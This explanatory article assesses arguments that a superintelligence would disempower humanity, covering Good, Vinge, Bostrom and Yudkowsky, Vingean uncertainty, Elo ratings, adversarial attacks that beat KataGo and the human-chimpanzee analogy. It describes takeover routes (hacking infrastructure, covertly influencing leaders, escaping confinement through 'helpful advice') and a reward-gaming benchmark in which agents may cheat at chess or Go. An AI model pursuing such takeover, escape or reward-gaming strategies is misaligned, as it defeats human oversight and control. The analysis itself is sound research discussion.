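# Superintelligence and Human Disempowerment: Arguments from Abilities That Are Hard to Imagine

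## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

One argument that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe begins with the expectation that people will eventually build a machine far more capable than humanity as a whole. Proponents argue that such a machine would win any serious conflict with humans, and that nobody can say beforehand how, much as chimpanzees could not have foreseen what humans would do to them. Alan Turing speculated along these lines in 1951. The best-known recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a general audience by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

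People who reject such arguments mostly accept the same facts about present-day AI as people who believe them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises and conclusions, and paired optimists with pessimists on existential risk. About two-thirds of the root disagreements, those from which the others followed, were about forecasts or cause and effect, and 19% were about present facts. The dispute is largely over premises that nobody can yet check against a working example.

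### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans, and groups of humans, in nearly all cognitive tasks that matter in practice. The usual starting point is the definition in philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) quotes: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. Yudkowsky and Soares also require a superintelligence to be smarter than humanity collectively. This matters because human power comes mostly from groups, and no one could run an army or a scientific field alone.

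Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Extinction is the extreme case. A machine that kept everyone alive and comfortable but powerless would also have disempowered humanity, so the argument does not need to show that people would die. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, likewise describe an AI takeover as a loss of humanity's control over its future.

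The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can constructively define a thing that nobody can currently conceive of. Superintelligence can be defined by what a system achieves, without specifying how, just as we can define a runner faster than anyone alive without knowing how such a runner would train. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, read Fearon as also discounting the threat because it is hard to conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply counters one reason for dismissing superintelligence but isn't evidence that it is likely.

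No superintelligence exists in December 2026, and Rendall and colleagues still call it "only a theoretical possibility". But the best AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They now play a crucial part in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues say is arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own progress.

### The steps

Set out in order, the argument runs:

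1. People can build a system far more capable than any human or group of humans.
2. Capability of that kind gives a system power over what happens in the world.
3. Humans cannot foresee the means that such a system would use.
4. So humans who opposed such a system would lose.

There is a hole between the premise about power and the conclusion. *Some* power is not *enough* power, and a general with the better plan can still lose to a general with more tanks. To close the hole one has to pull apart three claims that writers often run together: that the capability gap would be large, that the gap would decide a conflict, and that nobody can predict the way in which it would decide it. (A capability gap is the difference between what two agents can achieve in the same situation with the same resources.)

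Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A large gap in ability doesn't guarantee a win at noughts and crosses, because an ordinary adult who knows the game can hold any opponent to a draw. In other contests, a modest gap might be decisive. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, because it could copy itself almost at once, think much faster and work without breaks. A decisive advantage could also come from familiar methods. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists methods such as hacking critical infrastructure, paying people to carry out tasks, and covertly influencing world leaders. Unpredictability alone doesn't give an advantage, since a lottery player whose numbers nobody can predict is still very likely to lose.

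The conclusion that humans would lose depends on the claim that the gap in ability between humans and AI would be decisive. A gap can be called decisive if the stronger side no longer needs to keep deals with the weaker one. People keep deals with one another partly because neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that this balance may not exist between humans and sufficiently capable AI systems.

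Most of the comparisons people use to support the argument, with chimpanzees or conquered empires, involve contests between very unequal sides, so they lend little support to a prediction about a machine that is only slightly more capable than humans.

Step 4 could be true even if step 3, the premise about unpredictability, were false, because humans could lose to a plan they had seen coming. But step 3 matters when someone proposes a defence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suggests that AI companies could guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) more tightly, biology laboratories could improve their security, and cheap language models could monitor more capable ones for signs of malice. These defences close routes that somebody has already thought of. If a superintelligence had only such routes, enough precautions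 might keep even a large gap in ability from deciding the outcome. If it had others, nobody could know when the precautions were complete. Step 3 also explains why a believer may have no detailed story to offer when a sceptic asks for one.

How much the premise about power must establish depends on the definition of superintelligence. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in "all strategically relevant activities", including economic, scientific and military ones. On this definition, a superintelligence is better at war than humanity, and it almost follows that it would win. The first premise then becomes harder to defend, because defending it requires showing that people can build a system with superior military capacity as well as superior thought. Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly open about this. In *Isn't ChatGPT already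 a general intelligence?* (2025), on their book's website, they say they will assume that groups of humans cannot compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain, and they refer readers to a chapter of the book for the reasons.

Defining superintelligence in terms of cognitive tasks leaves open, as it should, whether such a system would be powerful. Kraus writes that "intelligence is not the same as power". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related complaint, arguing that Bostrom uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence in one book. If "intelligence" means one thing in the premise that people can build the system and another in the premise that the system would be powerful, the conclusion does not follow.

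### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could be far more capable than humans. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better, so it can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

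*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the difference with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. More minds help most when a task splits into parts. It isn't obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean. Bostrom says the three forms differ in *direct reach*, because they suit different tasks, but have the same *indirect reach*, because any of them could eventually develop the others.

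The evidence is strongest for advantages in speed and numbers. Engineers can measure how fast a chip switches, and Bostrom puts the components of a digital mind at about ten million times the speed of neurons. Software is also easy to copy. MIRI's *The Problem* relies on such advantages when it argues that progress will not stop at the human level. It adds the example of AlphaGo Zero, which went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human, without studying human games. This is good evidence against a natural ceiling at human ability in one well-defined task. It is weaker evidence about power, because playing Go requires nothing from the world outside the board.

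Quality is harder to measure. The premise about unforeseeable means depends on it most, because a person with enough time could in principle retrace what a very fast human-like mind had done.

### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

In 1951, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places these remarks near the start of a timeline of such ideas. Turing said little about why the machines' lead would become large.

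The standard reason to expect machines to surpass human abilities by a wide margin comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000, which did not happen.

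Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, added the claim about foresight. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reported that colleagues who tried to extrapolate technology honestly had begun to run into "an opaque wall across the future". He thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also argued that confining the machine would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape. Vinge called this fast thinking only "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed mattered most, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would ever add up to one human insight.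 Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality is much the same.

Vinge's claim that "our models must be discarded" at the point of superhuman intelligence creates a problem for the argument, because the model in which humans lose would have to be discarded too. Vinge did not claim to know the outcome. His essay describes human extinction as one possibility and also imagines a universe full of benevolent gods.

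Bostrom's 2014 book gave the debate much of its present vocabulary, including the definition and the three forms above. To connect capability to power, Bostrom also argued that humans dominate other species because of a fairly small difference in mental faculties, so a much larger difference should bring much greater power.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares offered an answer to the problem of the wall by distinguishing "hard calls" from "easy calls". A hard call depends on details nobody can track, while an easy call predicts an outcome that almost every path leads to. Quirk quotes their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows which numbers will come up in tomorrow's lottery, and for that reason any given ticket will almost certainly lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it falls into hot water, but the ice will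 melt. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is likewise "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, though how it would do so is a hard call. Adler notes in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they also treat the date of its arrival as a hard call. AI theorists use the term "Vingean uncertainty", after Vinge, for being unsure of a more capable agent's actions but confident of the outcome.

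The examples show that an outcome can be certain even when the path to it is unknown, but they don't show that a conflict with a superintelligence would be such a case. The odds of a lottery are known, and everyone has watched ice melt. No one has observed a war against a superintelligence, so confidence about the result has to come from the premises about size and power, and can be no firmer than those premises. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. The book itself mentions an easy call that failed, the case of Vesna Vulović, who survived when her airliner broke apart in the air in 1972.

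### Ability and motive

These steps concern a superintelligence's abilities, and the claim that it would turn against humans is a separate premise that needs its own defence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which takes its version of the argument from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, labels the two separately: "Possibility" covers whether people could build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity, and "Power-Seeking" covers whether some misaligned systems would seek power over humans. A person can consistently accept one and doubt the other. Quirk, for example, finds the ability plain but is much less certain that a superintelligence would decide to act against humans. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a similar position among strategists who hold the "dominance doctrine". These strategists expect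 superintelligence to overwhelm any rival's defences, but they also expect the state that builds it to stay in control. Predicting a conflict doesn't require assuming malice, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a superintelligence might harm people as a by-product of using up resources they need. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, sees the fundamental danger as the raw power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not the system escapes its owners' control.

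## How can anyone foresee the winner without foreseeing the moves?

The usual illustration of Vingean uncertainty is a game against a chess engine. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better chess than its programmers. If one of them could have predicted, unaided, exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, that programmer could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. None of them could play that well, so none could have predicted all its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, states the general rule that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

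The programmers could still predict the result. They knew that Deep Blue chose its moves in order to win and that it was good at this. As they improved it, they became less able to guess its next move and more confident that it would win.

Someone can be unsure of every move in a game and still be sure who will win. Imagine a spectator who has no idea which of twenty legal moves Deep Blue will make, and so gives each a probability of 5%. A second program picks its moves at random, using the spectator's probabilities. The spectator's predictions for any single move are the same for both programs, but any sensible spectator would bet on Deep Blue and against the random program. Deep Blue chooses its move by a calculation about the position that the spectator cannot do. A move that looks strange to the spectator is therefore probably a good one the spectator missed if Deep Blue made it, and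 a blunder if the random program did.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that anyone, given enough time, could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true, and it narrows the principle to what people can predict in the time they have, which is what matters in a real conflict. But a machine could then be unpredictable merely because it is fast, even if a human could follow all of its thoughts.

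Vinge came to the idea through fiction. He wrote a story called "Bookworm, Run!" but never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law* gives Yudkowsky's rephrasing, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Yudkowsky allows that authors can cheat a little. They can plant what the hero will need in an earlier chapter, choose only puzzles that the hero can solve, or decree that a clever-sounding plan works. Stories about how a superintelligence would defeat humanity may rely on the same kind of decree. It is also easier to write a character who thinks faster than the author than one who thinks better, because, as the novelist Larry Niven observed, a character can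 solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

A related idea is that an agent can be cognitively uncontainable, meaning that humans cannot imagine or search through all its options. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds a strong form, in which the agent also knows facts that humans don't, so humans would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. For example, people in the 11th century could have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know the physics that makes it work.

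However, a program can surprise humans without being better than they are. Arbital points out that it might search a part of the possibilities that humans handle badly while being less competent overall. A commenter in *more on predicting agents*, an online discussion, argues that if being hard to predict were intelligence, nothing would be smarter than a random number generator.

Another comment there describes Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict what the other will do but thinks it is a mistake. Only a trial would show whose approach works. The Deep Blue argument has the same gap between predicting a choice and knowing whether it is good, because a programmer who could foresee the engine's moves would also have to trust them enough to play them. Confidence that an agent will win must rest on evidence that its choices succeed.

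### What a rating measures

Chess has a great deal of such evidence, and the Elo rating condenses it into one number per player. The system, which *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) dates to 1961, adjusts each player's number after every result. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A is the weaker player by 400 points, the exponent is 1 and E is 1/11, or about 9%. If the gap is 800 points, the exponent is 2 and E is 1/101, or about 1%. A gap of 2,449 points would separate a player with a rating of 1,200 from one with a rating of 3,649. The exponent is then about 6.12, and the weaker player can expect about one point in 1.3 million games.

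An expected score is not quite a chance of winning, since 9% could mean nine wins in a hundred games or eighteen draws. Still, the winner can be much easier to predict than the moves. A spectator who guesses among twenty equally likely moves is right one time in twenty, while someone who bets on the stronger player across the largest of these gaps will almost never lose.

That last figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has played 1.3 million games to check it. Novices lose to club players, club players to masters, and masters to engines, and the formula adds up the gaps. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. This works only if strength adds up in that way, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) maintains in its subtitle that real-world games are "transitive, not additive". (In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.) *Measuring the Non-Transitivity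 in Chess* (2021) states that a rating is valid only within a given pool of players, which is a problem for comparing humans with engines, since each group plays mostly among itself. These doubts affect the exact figure more than the forecast. Even if the formula understated the weaker player's chances a hundredfold, that player's expected score would be only about one point in 13,000 games.

### When the inference holds

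An observer can predict victory from a player's skill only if the game leaves room for better play, the evidence of skill comes from that same game, and the observer knows what the player is trying to achieve.

The moves of an engine built to lose at chess could be just as hard to predict as Deep Blue's, but the engine would lose. The goals of a future superintelligence are unknown, so the inference can at most establish that it would win *if* it set out to defeat humans. Whether it would have that motive is a separate question. Still, it is possible to infer something about what a system does without knowing its final goals. For example, someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

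The inference fails in noughts and crosses because anyone who knows the game can force a draw, which leaves a stronger player no room to improve. Chess, by contrast, is a rich domain, one with so many options that players can keep finding better strategies. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a rich problem as one where more computing power keeps yielding improvements, large or small, on the best solution so far. A problem can be difficult without being rich. If it has only one good solution, which no feasible search can find, and the alternatives are all equally poor, a far more capable agent may do no better than a human.

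Richness comes in degrees. The opening books of KataGo, a free Go program, may be close to optimal on a 7×7 board, but 9×9 is much harder to analyse, and the full game uses 19×19. People can also misjudge how much room is left for better play. According to *Analysing KataGo* (2024), when Romein and Bal checked the two top programs for the board game Awari against a database of perfect play, the programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Experts had assumed that both were almost perfect.

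Conflict over the real world looks rich by any of these standards. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives geopolitics as an example of a domain whose known mechanics set no absolute bounds on what an agent could achieve, and argues that any field in which people keep discovering better strategies must be rich. Richness makes superior play possible, but how much that play is worth depends partly on how far anyone can predict events. The section "Where does extra intelligence stop helping?" discusses that limit.

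The inference also fails when one side can change the rules. A grandmaster's rating doesn't predict the result of a match in which the opponent may take the queen off the board. In Arbital's example, a computer that can do no better than draw at noughts and crosses turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. Every game takes place in the real world, so a player who can act on that world has many more options than the moves on the board. Researchers now build tests around this possibility. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward gaming (getting credit for a task by means its setters did not intend), includes favourable chess and Go positions that an AI agent must win against a strong engine. The agent can access files, make programming requests and reset the game up to six times.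 If an agent won by getting an engine to choose its moves, the win would be evidence of resourcefulness rather than skill at chess.

Humans can also change the rules, for example by cutting the power to a chess engine that they could never checkmate. Proponents reply that a superintelligence would anticipate this. They may well be right, but a chess rating is not evidence for it.

The hardest requirement to meet is evidence from the same domain. KataGo's ratings rest on about two million rating games, yet its website warns that they may be slightly inflated because the networks play only other KataGo networks. The project varies the opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, in which a network rises in the table by beating one particular rival. There are no such games from which to rate humanity against a superintelligence in a contest over the future of the world, because the two have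 never competed, and a bad outcome in the first contest might prevent a second.

One reply, used in MIRI's briefing, is to include superior skill in the definition of superintelligence. Predicting the winner then requires no record of past conflicts, but someone still has to show that people can build such a system.

A better reply appeals to performance across many separate fields. An employer who has watched someone do well on a dozen different projects can reasonably expect them to do well on the next. Similarly, if a system beat the best humans at engineering, persuasion, planning and military exercises, that would be evidence of how it would do in a conflict that drew on all of these. The evidence is stronger when the fields are more varied because, as a comment in *more on predicting agents* notes, a strategy can succeed once for many reasons, but repeated success in varied circumstances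 points to better decisions.

We can infer very little about whether an AI would win other contests from its skill at a single game. Arbital compares narrow game-playing programs to bees and beavers, which can build hives or dams but cannot combine the two. It nevertheless likens a superhuman Go player, which might beat the best human despite a two-stone handicap, to a sufficiently powerful AI that could defeat all the world's armies together if it had a protein-making machine and three days to prepare. The Go claim is well founded, but the military claim depends entirely on what "sufficiently powerful" means.

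A reader commenting on the same entry argues that many of the hard problems will come from systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. This is also a problem for the inference from many fields, because an average can hide a weak spot, and an opponent with a lot to lose will look for one.

### Programs that beat the champion and lose to beginners

Go gives the clearest evidence of how much an average can hide. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capturing enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how play might continue. Researchers measure the search in "visits" per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

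Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Each adversary started by playing randomly and practised against fixed copies of KataGo, first early versions and later stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

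The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

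They then trained another adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

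Yet the adversary is bad at Go. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The test was imperfect because the adversary was modelling its human opponent as a weak setting of KataGo, but other novices later beat it online. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the adversary. No single scale of strength can represent this cycle. The Elo formula, for example, converts the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo into a rating about 620 points above KataGo's.

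*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proposed that rock-paper-scissors effects are large at middling levels of skill and shrink rapidly towards the top, which suggested that such circles would be rare among strong players. But Wang and colleagues found a large one involving KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The likely reason is that KataGo had seldom encountered the relevant positions. One estimate, from the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, is that dangerous large rings of stones arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a player can win a great many games without ever facing the situation in which it is helpless.

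A person could exploit the weakness without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games, learned the trick, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. People have since used the trick against several other leading programs, including ones whose code is not public.

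Repairing the fault proved harder than finding it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary, and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs: more of this training, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the network with one of a different design, a vision transformer. The 2023 figure of 47% below comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other figures come from Tseng and colleagues.

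| Repair | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| The same, to May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 42% | 65,536 |
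| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs helped. Blocking any one fixed attack took little computing power, and in the alternating rounds the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. The separately trained attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Even so, every repaired program lost a large share of games to some new attacker, and most of the attacks were variations on the same ring, which a human beginner can learn to avoid. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got further with a network that mixes two designs, cutting an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a big improvement, but losing nearly a quarter of games to a bad player is still a serious problem.

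KataGo's developers have kept working on this weakness, and KataGo's *Extra Networks* says training against particular blind spots continued through 2025. In 2026 the project released strong transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says these misread complicated fights less often. The new design alone is no reason to think the weakness is gone, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had it too.

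People can also beat KataGo without any such trick if the terms are generous enough. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game of a match against it and won the next two, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Shin had a two-stone head start. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), that was worth about 17 points, and Shin had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose the terms to give each side a roughly equal chance, because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. The match therefore says little about hidden weaknesses, but it does show that KataGo's lead over the best human is one that a moderate handicap can offset. (Chess with missing pieces raises the same issue, and a later section deals with it.)

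David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". An Elo rating is evidence about the average case. It supports confidence that a player will beat opponents like those it has already faced, but much less confidence that it will beat one who has studied it for weaknesses. To conclude that a superintelligence would beat *everyone*, we would need some reason to think that it had no such weakness, or that nobody could find one in time.

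Finding a weakness in time could be very hard. The adversaries trained against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not detect what they were doing, and the ring attack took the equivalent of more than 2,000 days of computing on one graphics processor (the researchers ran many at once). Humans facing a hostile superintelligence might get no practice games, and it could change its strategy after a defeat. People later beat other Go programs with the same trick, which leaves some hope that a weakness found in one system would carry over to another, perhaps from a weaker AI to a stronger one.

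In the same experiments, a program that was worse at Go than a beginner beat one of the best players in the world by exploiting a blind spot in that player's game. If human institutions have similar blind spots, a machine might defeat them without being a superintelligence.

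## Is the human lead over chimpanzees a guide to a machine's lead over humans?

Humanity has never competed with a superintelligence, so proponents look for a past contest between unequal minds, usually the one between humans and the other great apes. People decide how much forest gorillas keep, even though gorillas are far stronger.

### Three versions of the comparison

Bostrom makes the comparison with gorillas. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of his book, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains", so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. If machines came to surpass humans in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

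Envisioning's *Gorilla Problem* credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with popularising the comparison, and he is associated with a more cautious version of it. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* defines this "gorilla problem" as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. The definition leaves open whether the problem has a solution.

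*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, the last two almost touching, and room to continue to the right. In everyday life, the line seems to run only from the village idiot to Einstein, because those are the only minds people deal with socially. Yudkowsky puts these two close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few "engine tweaks" between them, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky admits that his own candidates for the right-hand end, such as computers the size of planets, come from science fiction.

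Yudkowsky argues in his essay only that intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's, and he makes no claim about power. Bostrom combined this idea with the comparison to gorillas, which suggests that the gap would matter because greater intelligence can bring power. According to Brundage's review of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in thinking that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence.

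People will design the first superintelligence, or at least the machine that designs it, whereas apes did not design humans. Bostrom counts this as humanity's one advantage, since "we get to make the first move". We can't use the comparison with apes to judge how much this advantage is worth, because apes never had it.

### What apes and small children can do

If humans owe their position to generally better brains, they should beat apes at most kinds of mental task, and the lead should show early. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half, who were too young to have learned to read. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as space, quantity and cause, and others concerned dealing with another individual. The samples were large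 for this kind of work, with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children were clearly ahead of both ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results contradict the idea that humans simply have more "general intelligence" (abstract reproduced in Bownds 2007, *Social cognitive skills unique to humans*). They favour the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another and their other cognitive advantages followed from those skills.

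A toddler is a poor stand-in for an adult, though. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the chimpanzees had a mean age of ten, so the test compared immature humans with much older apes. A ten-year-old human would easily beat them at most tasks involving quantity or cause, but would also have had years of teaching, and its effects are hard to separate from the brain's contribution. The experiment tested children at an age when culture had had little time to affect them, and found that their advantage over chimpanzees was mainly in social skills.

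Later uses of the same tests suggest that they rank species only crudely. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys scored much as apes do. Ravens did too. Monkeys have much smaller brains than chimpanzees, and ravens have much smaller brains than monkeys. Either brain size matters less than one would think, or the tests miss the abilities that a larger brain provides.

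Chimpanzees also have some of the social abilities that humans have. The review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that they keep track of what others can see and look in anticipation towards where someone wrongly believes an object is. They can also reason about evidence. ThePrint's *AI thinks it's smart. Chimps may beg to differ* describes a study at a sanctuary in Uganda, in which between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each of five experiments. They chose between two containers after seeing or hearing hints about which one held food. When the researchers undermined a hint, for instance by revealing that the fruit was only a picture, the chimpanzees discounted it, went back to weaker clues they remembered, and changed their choice.

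Chimpanzees may even do better than people on some tasks. The philosopher Vinding writes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that they have superior working memory and can beat humans at certain maze video games. The memory claim comes from tests in which a young chimpanzee recalled the positions of briefly shown numerals better than university students did. Critics have pointed out that the chimpanzee had practised far more than the students, so the result is weak evidence that chimpanzees as a species have better working memory.

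Human brains are only about three times larger than chimpanzee brains, but humans are far more than three times as powerful. Bostrom thinks this suggests that a small improvement in brains can bring an enormous gain in power, while critics think it suggests that most of humans' power came from something other than their brains.

### Where human power came from

Chronology supports the critics. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For most of that time, an observer would not have predicted that humans would soon dominate the Earth. The writer David Chapman, quoted in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further and says that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". That is probably too strong, because even early humans depended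 on cooking and other food preparation that they had to learn from one another. But innate intelligence can't have risen much since farming began. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, interviewed in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), says that scientists have the same brains people had in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended with the last ice age. She thinks something in those brains makes science possible, along with "all sorts of other institutional and social things".

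In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes how much economic growth sped up while human brains stayed nearly the same. In early human prehistory, it took about a million years for productive capacity to grow enough to keep one million more people alive. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and the world economy now grows by that amount every ninety minutes.

Cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that people pass on and improve over generations, has grown beyond what any one person could invent. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, illustrates its importance by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace observes that a great deal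 of intelligence went into Bob's comfort, but very little of it was his own. A genius in Bob's society lives much as he does.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in *The Secret of Our Success*. European explorers stranded in places where local people lived comfortably often died unless those people taught them how to survive there. Some isolated societies became too small to maintain their shared knowledge and lost the ability to make complicated things such as boats, presumably without anyone becoming less intelligent.

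Saying that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent attributes a collective achievement to an individual ability. Grace illustrates the problem for forecasts about AI with the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people worked for several years to build the first atomic bomb. John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people who ever lived, joined them, and the project still took years. We should therefore not expect a machine somewhat more intelligent than one person to out-invent a hundred thousand people. Grace says that reasoning from being more intelligent than one person to out-inventing that many is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

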